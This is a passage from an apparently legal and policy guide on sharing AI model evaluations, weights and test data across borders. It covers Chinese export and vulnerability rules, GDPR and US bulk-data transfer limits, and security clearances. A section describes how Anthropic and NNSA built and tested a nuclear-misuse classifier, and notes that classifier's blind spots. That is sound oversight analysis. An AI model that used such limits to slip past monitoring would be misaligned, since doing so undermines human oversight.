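A model that a laboratory plans to publish next month isn't "already" in the public domain, so giving a foreign evaluator an early copy of the weights for testing is still an export. The same seems true of sharing an unpublished manuscript that describes a listed technique. The Chinese announcement has no equivalent of the American rule on manuscripts under review.

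The ministry says it will issue automatic licences for some exports almost as soon as the exporter files. These exports include open-source releases of technology, joint research using resources abroad, and deployment in a company's own cloud overseas. The licence for joint research might suit a collaboration between a Chinese laboratory and a European institute, though an independent evaluator may not want to call itself the laboratory's research partner.

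Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters have to register before they export any technology in the draft. According to the ministries' announcement, this applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or come under foreign ownership or control, and in other cases the commerce ministry specifies. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is covered. When they register, they have to give the recipient, the country, the technology, its purpose and the expected value. They also have to register exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

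Registration appears to be quick, at least for large companies. The CCTV-affiliated account wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it and had then released technology as open source and licensed it abroad. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports in English that the companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", which makes registration sound more like an approval than the Chinese text does. Neither company immediately confirmed the report. It also covers only these two companies, and the government wants to advertise their success abroad.

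### Undisclosed software flaws

China has stricter rules than the United States on sharing software flaws with foreign reviewers. Under regulations in force since September 2021, people and organisations in China may not give an undisclosed flaw in a network product to anyone abroad except the product's provider. If a Chinese laboratory's model finds a flaw in American database software, the laboratory may tell the American provider but not a professor in London who wants to check the model's hacking ability, even if the professor signs a confidentiality agreement.

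The regulations also require providers to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. A foreign evaluator who reports a flaw in a Chinese laboratory's software can therefore expect the Chinese government to learn of it almost immediately, possibly before it is fixed. Evaluators thus have reason to agree on a disclosure plan before testing starts, and to test models on flaws that software makers have already fixed or on flaws planted in software written for the test.

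### Important data and personal data leaving China

Chinese law defines "important data" as data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if leaked or misused. A laboratory must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before sending such data abroad. Rules from March 2024 simplified compliance, because a company now has to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have told it to or have published a notice covering the data.

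The same rules set thresholds for personal data. They count the people whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of that year:

| People whose data the company has sent abroad | Usual requirement |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000, with no sensitive data | None of the three procedures below |
| 100,000 to under 1 million, with no sensitive data | Standard contract or certification |
| Fewer than 10,000, with sensitive data | Standard contract or certification |
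| 1 million or more, or 10,000 or more with sensitive data | Security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment before sending any personal data abroad, apart from some exempt transfers. Sensitive data includes health records, so sending 8,000 users' conversations about their illnesses would require at least a standard contract or certification. If the laboratory had already sent 3,000 other people's sensitive records abroad that year, the total would pass 10,000 and require an assessment. The authorities have 45 working days after accepting the application to complete the assessment, or longer in complicated cases.

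Letting someone in another country open the records on a server in China counts as sending them abroad. Properly anonymised records are outside the personal-data rules. Personal data that a company collected abroad and processed in China is also exempt, as long as the company added no personal or important data from China. A laboratory could use this exemption to give European users' conversations to a European evaluator, who would then have to comply with the GDPR.

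### A closed Chinese model and an evaluator in Berlin

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou has a closed model with 2.4 trillion parameters, trained without core or important data. The laboratory wants an evaluator in Berlin to test how much the model helps with biology and hacking.

The laboratory first offers access through an API. The model exceeds the parameter threshold, but its weights stay in China, so according to the ministry this isn't an export of the model and doesn't need registration. The laboratory still has to check anything else it sends. An unpublished annex explaining how it trained the model could contain listed technology, and answers about pathogens could fall under the dual-use controls.

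If an evaluator abroad runs hacking tests over the API and their prompts lead the model to an undisclosed flaw, the laboratory may have provided that flaw to someone abroad, even though none of its staff knew about it. The 2021 regulations are unclear on this point. Using repaired or planted flaws avoids most of the problem, but the test is then a weaker measure of whether the model can find new ones.

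The evaluator then has to send the report from Berlin to Hangzhou. If the report contains listed technology, sending it is an export from the EU, and neither the general authorisation nor the exemption for partner countries applies to China. The same rules cover even a passage that the Chinese model wrote, because the EU regulation depends on where the technology is going and has no exception for returning it to its source. The evaluator could send scores and general criticism while waiting for a decision on the rest.

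The evaluator then asks for the weights, perhaps to test whether the safeguards survive retraining. Copying them to Berlin would be a local deployment abroad, and the public-domain exclusion doesn't cover the closed model. Until the final catalogue takes effect, an agreement letting the evaluator use the weights would probably count as licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, so the laboratory should register first.

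If the draft becomes final in its current form, the laboratory will need a licence. Under China's existing regulations on technology exports, the authorities have 30 working days to decide whether to allow the export in principle and another 15 to issue the licence after the parties sign a contract. The official steps can therefore take nine weeks, even if the parties agree on the contract immediately. An automatic licence would be much quicker, but the laboratory would have to show that the test was joint research or met another of the conditions.

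Alternatively, the laboratory could put the weights in its own cloud in Europe and give the evaluator limited access to retrain the model there. The ministry has named a company's own overseas cloud as a lower-risk case that can qualify for an automatic licence. The evaluator would lose some independence, because the laboratory could watch or interrupt its work, but could still run tests that an ordinary API doesn't allow.

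If the evaluator receives its own copy and wants a subcontractor in London to help, it should ask the laboratory before sending anything. The laboratory registered one recipient in one country, and the interim rules generally call for a separate form for each recipient.

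## Sharing evaluation data that contains personal information

Export controls depend on what someone could make with the material, but data-protection law can restrict sharing it because of the people it describes. For example, a laboratory may have no easy lawful way to show a reviewer in Shanghai a set of chat logs in which users discuss their illnesses, even if the logs contain nothing useful for building a weapon.

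### Where personal information turns up

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to what users tell chatbots about their health. A US rule on bulk data also restricts health information, including information that doesn't come from a doctor. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of official answers about the rule, gives exercise logs from a fitness app as an example. A chat in which someone mentions their antidepressants would therefore probably count as health information under the rule.

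Personal information in AI agents' logs is easy to overlook. Suppose a test asks an agent to tidy an employee's inbox. The log may contain the names of everyone who wrote to her, and those people never agreed to the developer's terms. File paths often contain usernames, and error messages may contain email addresses. A script that deletes the "name" column won't remove any of these.

A recording of someone's voice or face is personal data if a listener or viewer could recognise them. It gets the GDPR's extra protection for biometric data only when someone uses technical means to identify a particular person from it. Similarly, the US rule covers faces and voice prints only if they are "enrolled in a biometric system". Both definitions would probably cover data used to test whether a model can match faces to names, but not data used to test whether it can describe holiday photos.

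Conversations that testers write about invented patients avoid most of these problems, though the file may still name the testers.

### When removing names is enough

Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and someone keeps a key that links the codes to people. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, which is data in which nobody could reasonably identify the people. For years it was unclear how the law treats a recipient who gets the coded data without the key.

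The main authority is now *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on possible compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte for analysis. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code, and only the Board could link the codes to the people who wrote the comments. Five complaints followed because the Board had not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

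The court decided that the comments were still personal data for the Board, which held the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. A theoretical chance of identifying someone doesn't make the data personal if doing so is illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and work. The court did not find that Deloitte met these conditions, and it sent the case back to the lower court.

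The case was about a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets the two laws' shared definitions in the same way.

Chat logs are harder to anonymise than comments on a bank's valuation. If a user writes that she runs the only pharmacy in a named village and that her son has epilepsy, a reviewer with a search engine can identify her even if her name has been replaced with a code. Before sending the logs, a laboratory could ask a colleague who doesn't have the key linking codes to names to try to identify the users in 100 of them, with the help of a good AI model. If the colleague identifies even three, the laboratory should treat the set as personal data.

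Under the ruling, if the recipient passes the coded data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal again for that transfer. A contract with a reviewer should therefore forbid onward sharing and attempts at identification. The contract is useful evidence, but it is not a legal prohibition, so the laboratory still has to remove the details that make identification easy.

Coding the data doesn't remove the duty to tell the people it describes who will receive it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether the organisation itself can identify people. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), makes the same point. A developer that wants to show European users' chats to outside evaluators should mention such recipients in its privacy notice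 before it collects the chats.

The court did not decide whether sending coded data abroad still requires the GDPR's safeguards for transfers when the recipient can't identify anyone. Because the data remains personal for the developer that holds the key, the cautious course is to use the safeguards anyway.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write a version of this approach into the GDPR. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person it relates to. EU data-protection authorities objected that the new wording went further than the court had. The existing definition applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a change.

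### A transfer out of the EU, step by step

The GDPR can apply to a company in California if it offers its chatbot to people in the EU. It then protects anyone who uses the chatbot there, whatever their citizenship, including an American in Berlin.

The company first needs a lawful basis for using the chats in a review. It will often rely on its "legitimate interests", which means weighing its need for the review against the users' interests. To use health data, it also needs a specific exception, such as the user's explicit consent or a national law on scientific research. If no exception applies, the company should remove the health chats.

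Under the minimisation principle, the company may share only what the reviewer needs. A reviewer checking whether an automated grader detected harmful advice needs the question and the answer, but not the user's email address, location or payment history.

The company then checks whether the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for the destination, which is a finding that the country's law protects personal data well enough. If there is one, the company can send the data there much as it would to another EU country. Japan, South Korea and Britain have such decisions, but China does not. A decision may leave out some recipients. The 2019 decision on Japan excluded universities that use the data for academic studies, so it might cover a consultancy in Tokyo but not a professor there.

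Without an adequacy decision, the company usually relies on standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has written and the two parties sign unchanged. Because the clauses bind the reviewer but not the reviewer's government, the company must also assess whether authorities in the destination could obtain the data more freely than EU law would accept. If they could, the company must either add protection, such as coding the data and keeping the key in Europe, or not send the data.

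The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, such as when a person explicitly consents to the transfer after learning of its risks. Consent could work for 50 volunteers in a study, but not for thousands of users whom the company never asked. Regulators also don't accept these exceptions as a basis for routine transfers.

### Opening a file from abroad

Whether viewing personal data from abroad counts as a transfer depends on who the viewer is. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it a transfer when a company makes personal data available to a separate organisation outside the EU. A Dublin company therefore makes a transfer when it gives a login to an outside reviewer in Boston. If one of its own employees opens the same data on a business trip to Boston, that is not a transfer, although the company must still keep the data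 secure.

In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely. TikTok had used standard contractual clauses, but the regulator found that it had not properly assessed Chinese law and so had not shown that the data had protection equivalent to that in the EU. A laboratory that gives a reviewer in Shanghai remote access to Europeans' personal data would also have to show equivalent protection.

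### The United States and Britain

The EU's adequacy decision for the United States, adopted in July 2023, covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which requires them to certify each year that they follow its principles. Only organisations under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can join, which excludes many universities and nonprofits. Academic and nonprofit evaluators will therefore often need standard contractual clauses instead.

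In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected the first court challenge to the framework, brought by the French politician Philippe Latombe. He appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020. A laboratory that relies on the framework for a long review should keep signed clauses ready and check the status of the appeal before each new transfer.

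The rules on transfers to Britain are more stable. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its adequacy decision until December 2031, so a laboratory in Berlin can send personal data to a reviewer in London without standard contractual clauses.

Britain has its own version of the GDPR, with separate paperwork. A London laboratory that sends British users' chats to a country without British approval can use Britain's International Data Transfer Agreement or a British addendum to the EU clauses. It can rely on the Data Privacy Framework only if the American recipient has also joined the framework's British extension.

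### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The United States long had no general restriction on sending Americans' personal data abroad. Since 8 April 2025 it has had one for a few countries, in part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Justice's programme page, *Data Security*, describes the restrictions as "effectively export controls". They were still in the regulations in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

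The text of the rule, the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, names six countries of concern: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also restricts dealings with "covered persons", who are mainly:

- foreign organisations that are based in one of those countries, or at least half owned by its government or by other covered persons
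- foreign individuals who work for such an organisation or government
- foreign individuals who live mainly in one of those countries

Citizenship alone doesn't make someone a covered person. A British professor who lives in Shanghai is a covered person, and so is a French engineer in Paris who works for a company headquartered in China. A Chinese professor at a university in Paris isn't. A Chinese student in Boston counts as a US person, as does an American in Beijing. Relying on a list of nationalities compiled for an export check would therefore misclassify several of these people. The Attorney General can also designate individuals, who then remain covered persons wherever they are.

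A laboratory can't avoid the rule by flying the Shanghai professor to Boston to read the data. The professor would count as a US person during the visit, but a trip arranged for that purpose is evasion, which the rule prohibits.

The rule applies to "bulk" data, with a different threshold for each type:

| Data about US persons | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
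| Other large-scale biological data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Device location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with an IP address | 100,000 people |
| A mixture | The lowest threshold among its types |

The count covers everything the same company has shared with the same recipient over 12 months. Removing names doesn't lower it, because the rule also counts anonymised, coded and encrypted data. Careful coding may take a health benchmark outside the GDPR for its recipient, but it doesn't change the American count.

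Here is how the count would work for a benchmark built from American patients' records:

| What the company shares with one reviewer | Bulk? |
|---|---|
| Records of 9,000 patients | No |
| 15,000 conversations with 6,000 patients | No, because the rule counts people |
| Records of 9,000 patients, then of 1,500 others eight months later | Yes, because the total is 10,500 |
| Records of 9,000 patients with the location of each one's phone | Yes, because the location threshold is 1,000 |
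| Records of 9,000 patients with genetic test results for 150 of them | Yes, because the genomic threshold is 100 |
| 20,000 invented patients | No, because the data isn't about real people |

Data that is already widely available to the public doesn't count either, so a reviewer in China can use a health benchmark from an open repository.

The rule covers any amount of sensitive personal data that a party to the deal markets as coming from current or recent former US government employees. If a laboratory offered even 50 health chats as "conversations with military personnel", the rule could cover them.

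### Paid reviewers, unpaid co-authors and exempt research

Whether a laboratory may share a data set above the threshold depends on the arrangement and the type of data. The rule covers four kinds of arrangement: data brokerage, vendor agreements, employment agreements and investment agreements. Paying the Shanghai professor to review bulk health data is probably a vendor agreement. The laboratory may do this if it follows security requirements from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, such as masking and encryption, and meets the rule's other conditions. It may not sell or license the data to the professor at all. The rule prohibits all four arrangements for bulk genomic and similar biological data.

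Unpaid collaboration can fall outside the rule. In one of the rule's examples, an American researcher shares bulk biological data on Americans with a co-author in a country of concern for several months while they write a journal article. This isn't data brokerage, because no money or anything else of value changes hands. In the next example, a university in a country of concern funds the American's research and requires the data in return, which is brokerage. An unpaid peer reviewer looks more like the co-author, although none of the brokerage examples involves peer review. The distinction makes little sense as a security measure, since the same file could reach the same person either way.

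The rule has no general exemption for research. Work under a federal grant can be exempt, but the University of Rochester tells its researchers that the grant must direct or authorise the particular sharing. A grant that only paid for equipment wouldn't be enough. Another exemption covers clinical investigations that support an application to the US Food and Drug Administration. This might help a company testing a diagnostic AI as a medical device. Users' consent doesn't create an exemption. A laboratory can apply for a licence, and the department aims to answer within 45 days of receiving a complete application.

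Access to a model can also amount to access to data. In another of the rule's examples, a US company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and licenses it worldwide, and knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the data when prompted. The rule prohibits licensing the chatbot to a covered person. Evaluators often test whether a model leaks its training data, so a developer should run that test inside the United States before offering the model to a reviewer in China.

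The rule defines "access" more broadly than the Export Administration Regulations define "release". A person who can read or copy the data has access under the rule, even if they never open the file.

### 20,000 chats and three reviewers

Suppose a company has 20,000 chat logs, each from a different user, and wants outsiders to check how well its automated grader spots harmful medical advice. Of the users, 6,000 live in the EU and 14,000 are US persons. Of the US persons, 9,500 discuss their own health. An Irish subsidiary holds the EU users' logs. The reviewers are a nonprofit in Boston, a consultancy in Tokyo and a professor in Shanghai, and the company will pay all three.

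| Reviewer | 6,000 European logs | 14,000 American logs |
|---|---|---|
| Boston nonprofit | Standard clauses and an assessment of US law | Outside the bulk-data rule |
| Tokyo consultancy | Adequacy decision | Allowed, with a ban on onward sale if the company licenses the data |
| Shanghai professor | Standard clauses, but the assessment of Chinese law is hard to pass | Depends on the count |

The European columns assume that the company has a lawful basis for the review and has removed what the reviewers don't need.

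In the professor's case, the 9,500 health chats fall below the threshold of 10,000. If the logs also contain the name and IP address of every American in them, the set combines two types of data and the lower threshold, still 10,000, applies. On a cautious reading, the identifiers of 14,000 people exceed that threshold and make the whole set bulk. If the company removes the identifiers, only the health data remains and the count returns to 9,500. Patients still count toward the health total after their names are removed, but removing a whole type of data can change which threshold applies.

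The company also has to count what it shared over the past year. If it showed the same professor health chats from 600 other Americans in March, the total is 10,100 and the security requirements apply.

Sharing a smaller sample is the better solution. A random sample of 1,000 logs would be enough to measure the grader's error rate to within about three percentage points. The company could give the Boston and Tokyo reviewers the full sample, including about 300 European logs, and give the professor only the 700 or so American ones. The professor's margin of error would be slightly larger, at just under four points. More importantly, the professor couldn't tell whether the grader works in German or French unless the company added invented chats in those languages. If the reviewer needs the original European logs, a secure enclave may help, though viewing logs through one can still count as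 a transfer.

The professor's report needs a check too, because it leaves China under that country's own data rules.

### Asking reviewers about their nationality

Many export checks require knowing a reviewer's citizenship, which is personal data. If an evaluator in Berlin emails its staff's passport details to California, that transfer needs the same steps as transferring the chats. The evaluator also needs a lawful basis under the GDPR. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member state law, so a US export regulation doesn't qualify by itself. The evaluator will usually have to rely on legitimate interests and explain why it needs each detail.

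US law forbids most employers with at least four staff from discriminating by citizenship status or national origin in hiring, unless another law requires it. Export rules seldom require as much discrimination as employers assume, because they treat green-card holders and refugees like citizens. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle claims that its export-compliance checks discriminated against immigrants. Among other things, it had required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work.

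Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race. Its exception for acts that legislation requires covers only British legislation, not American regulations such as the ITAR. A London laboratory that drops a reviewer because of their nationality to comply with the ITAR may therefore break British law. The ITAR offers an alternative for employers that can't sort staff by nationality, partly to avoid this conflict.

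A laboratory is better off asking reviewers only for the information the relevant rule requires. The bulk-data rule depends on where reviewers live and whom they work for, so a laboratory checking only that rule has no reason to ask foreign reviewers for their citizenship. For an export check, it can first choose experts on merit and then ask them all the same questions. Someone outside the selection team can record each answer and the date without keeping a copy of the passport.

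### Anthropic's policy change

These questions became harder after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which couldn't check its users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own nationality controls.

Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the order, and it took effect on 8 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* and the before-and-after text at ConductAtlas. HSF Kramer reported that Anthropic updated the policy after the order to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, "presumably" to comply, but the dates make that explanation doubtful.

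Anthropic's summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, mentions checks of age and identity but not nationality. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the checks can involve government identity documents, selfies and templates of facial geometry. Anthropic told TechCrunch that they apply to a "small subset of users" whose accounts it has flagged for possible violations. The Next Web dates the identity verification details to 17 June, so Anthropic may have added something after the order. A passport shows its holder's nationality, so Anthropic could learn it from these checks without asking.

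The change applies only to consumer accounts and did not create a nationality check for every user. It wouldn't cover most professional reviewers, because an evaluator that tests models through Anthropic's developer platform works under separate commercial terms. The policy does now describe the data Anthropic collects from people who take part in its studies, surveys and interviews.

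## Reviewing classified material

A company can choose a reviewer and then apply for an export licence to cover the transfer. For classified material, the government also has to approve the reviewer as an individual. If the British expert in San Francisco from the first example has a green card, they can read controlled biology questions there without an export licence. But a green card doesn't normally make someone eligible for a US security clearance, which the expert would need to read classified questions.

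### Clearance and need to know

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, contains the main US rules and sets three levels of classification: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A reader must have a clearance for the right level, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and need that particular information for authorised government work, a condition called "need to know". A biologist with a Top Secret clearance for vaccine research therefore can't read the results of a classified hacking test out of interest.

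The need-to-know requirement gives the government a lot of control over a review panel. If an agency thinks two reviewers are enough, it can turn away a third who has the right clearance. A developer can't overrule that decision, even if the third reviewer is the most likely to find a mistake.

Reviewers can't apply for clearance by themselves. A government agency or approved contractor has to sponsor them, and the investigation can take months. The building and computers they use also need approval, so a cleared professor can't read a secret annex at home.

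Clearance also limits what reviewers can say afterwards. They may have to submit anything they write about the subject for government review before publishing it. A cleared reviewer who thinks a developer's safety argument is wrong may be unable to explain why in public.

### Markings for foreigners and allies

Some documents carry a second marking that further limits who may read them. NOFORN means the document may not go to foreign nationals, including green-card holders. "REL TO" is followed by a list of countries that may receive the document. For example, "REL TO USA, GBR" allows release to Britain, and "FVEY" stands for the Five Eyes countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

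Under a REL TO marking, a British reader still needs a suitable British clearance and a need to know, and the document has to travel through channels that both governments have approved. A third marking, ORCON, requires recipients to get the originating agency's permission before they pass the information on. A British institute that received an ORCON report from a US agency couldn't show it to its own outside adviser until that agency agreed.

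### Clearance in the United States, Britain and the EU

The US government normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens. An agency can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to a specific project, but only to information the United States could release to that person's country. The agency must also be able to investigate the previous ten years of the person's life.

Britain puts more weight on residence. Its Security Check, for regular access to secret material, usually requires about five years of living in Britain, and Developed Vetting, for regular access to top secret material, usually requires about ten. These periods are guidelines, because their purpose is to provide enough history to check. Britain has no general rule that the person must be British, though some jobs and documents require it. An Indian professor might therefore get a British clearance after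 twelve years in London, but normally couldn't get an American one after twelve years in Boston.

The EU's institutions classify their own information at four levels. Access to the lowest, RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED, requires a need to know and a security briefing but no clearance. The three higher levels also require a clearance, which a national authority issues after an investigation. EU classified information can be shared with the United States or Britain under security agreements if the body that produced it consents. Member states also classify their own information, so EU clearance doesn't let a reviewer in Berlin read a secret French report.

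| | Who does the vetting | Nationality | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US government | US citizens, with narrow exceptions | No fixed period, but the history must be checkable |
| Britain | British government | Depends on the post and the document | Usually 5 years for secret, 10 for top secret |
| EU institutions | Normally the person's own member state | Outsiders rely on agreements with their governments | Depends on national rules |

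A panel with one American, one Briton and one German may therefore need three sponsors and three investigations, and the Briton and the German still could not read any page marked NOFORN.

### Nuclear information that starts out secret

Information usually becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that is owned by, produced by or for, or controlled by the US government. A private company's own biology results are therefore not normally classified, though the company may still need an export licence to share them.

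Nuclear weapons information is different. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in 1946. Under the current law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it covers:

- the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Any information in these areas is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it or whether anyone has marked it as secret, unless the government has declassified it. The government has declassified a great deal, including most of the science behind nuclear power stations, but many details of weapon design are still secret.

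The government interprets this as something that can apply to people who never had access to a secret. In 1979 it sued to stop the American magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for about six months, until similar information appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case. No appeals court decided whether the government can restrict information that private citizens work out for themselves.

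A language model does something similar to what Morland did, and much faster. If it combines declassified physics into a working detail of a weapon, its answer may be Restricted Data even though its developer has never held a secret document. The developer can't easily find out, because the people who could recognise the detail have clearances, and they could reveal a secret just by marking the answer correct. A company that writes and grades its own 200 biology questions would therefore be unwise to do the same for bomb design.

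Foreign reviewers face a further barrier because the United States can share Restricted Data with another country only under a special agreement. Britain has had a broad one since 1958, but it covers sharing between governments and doesn't help a professor at a British university who is reviewing a company's report.

### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. Because the model was inside a secure system, NNSA's experts could ask it classified questions without the questions leaving that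 system. Anthropic did not publish the findings.

NNSA went on to test later Claude models in its own secure cloud and give Anthropic feedback, according to an Anthropic official quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic started building a classifier to spot worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they did this even though NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

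NNSA first wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier.

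In Anthropic's published results from this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Outsiders can use these figures to estimate the mix of prompts, which Anthropic did not spell out. If every error was a missed weapons prompt, about 73% of the prompts were about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts, so roughly 80 were harmless. Getting all 80 right is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%.

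That matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. The classifier flagged some harmless ones when Anthropic ran it on real traffic, during a period of news about nuclear weapons and the Middle East. A second system, which analyses several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as discussions of current events.

The test also can't show how well the classifier would handle dangerous questions that were too secret for NNSA to put on its list, and no outsider can measure this weakness. The prompts came from NNSA's examples and the classifier came from its list, so a high score shows that the classifier learned what the agency was willing to share.

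Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, has a more basic objection. According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater", because a model that never saw nuclear secrets in training can't reveal any. Her argument may underestimate what a capable model could work out from public physics. NNSA's classified tests are the best evidence on this point, but critics can't see the results.

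The lack of access also affects Anthropic's own tests. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 concludes that the model couldn't raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. This was less clear than the company would like, partly because "information access restrictions" limited its understanding of who might do this and what they would need. An uncleared outside reviewer would have the same gap, so their agreement with Anthropic wouldn't add much on this point.

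### What outsiders learn from a classified test

The public may hear nothing about a classified test, or only that it took place. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than under the publicly known arrangement for voluntary pre-release testing, set up by an executive order of June 2026. VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but does not name them. If that is right, the results that become public are a poor guide to how often models fail.

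When something does come out, it is usually one of the following:

| What becomes public | What an outsider can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A pass or fail | Who ran the test, and whether the released model is the one they tested | The questions, the pass mark and how close the result was |
| A summary with figures | Whether the figures fit together, and how large the sample was | Whether the questions covered the real danger |
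| A changed safeguard | How it handles unclassified prompts, if its effects are visible | Whether it would stop the classified ones |

Reporting only a pass or fail hides the most detail about a result. Suppose an agency asks a model 100 classified questions and fails it if it answers 50 or more correctly. A model that answers 9 correctly and one that answers 49 both pass, but the second should worry people much more. The agency could publish "fewer than 10 correct" for the first model without revealing any question, although an enemy might still learn something about the model's abilities.

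A changed safeguard looks like stronger evidence, because someone evidently found a reason to change it. Outsiders can test whether the model has become too cautious by asking it about nuclear medicine or reactor coursework. Even this is difficult with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, because the company described it as monitoring a share of Claude's traffic, and users may not be able to tell when it has flagged them.

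### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

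Outsiders could check this work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone with the code could run the attack and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result only made an attack faster, so experts had to check the mathematics. Even with a computer-checked proof, they had to make sure it proved the right statement.

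By December, the most important findings were private. On 2 December, the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers. The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

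In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said the findings were not an immediate threat and didn't affect the new post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and consulted the government closely on what to disclose, and they would not publish their methods. The statement didn't mention a pause.

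It is still unclear exactly what the government asked for and who complied. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reported a request, but wasn't sure every company had followed it. On 8 December the NSA responded that it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). The government probably did make some request, since separate reports describe one. The NSA's statement is consistent with that, because a pause in a single field needn't slow AI as a whole.

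Outside cryptographers can't check the companies' reassurance that their research poses no immediate threat. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) pointed out that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards, or explained whether the findings broke them or only weakened the assumptions behind them. The best public evidence is the companies' plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. That suggests they take the problem seriously but don't expect an immediate disaster.

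### Losing access before anything is classified

A British cryptographer at one of these companies could lose access in two steps. The company would first limit the findings to a few employees, then stop the research or move it to a team that works with the NSA. Neither step requires a new law or formal classification, so the cryptographer would have no licence to apply for and no classification decision to challenge.

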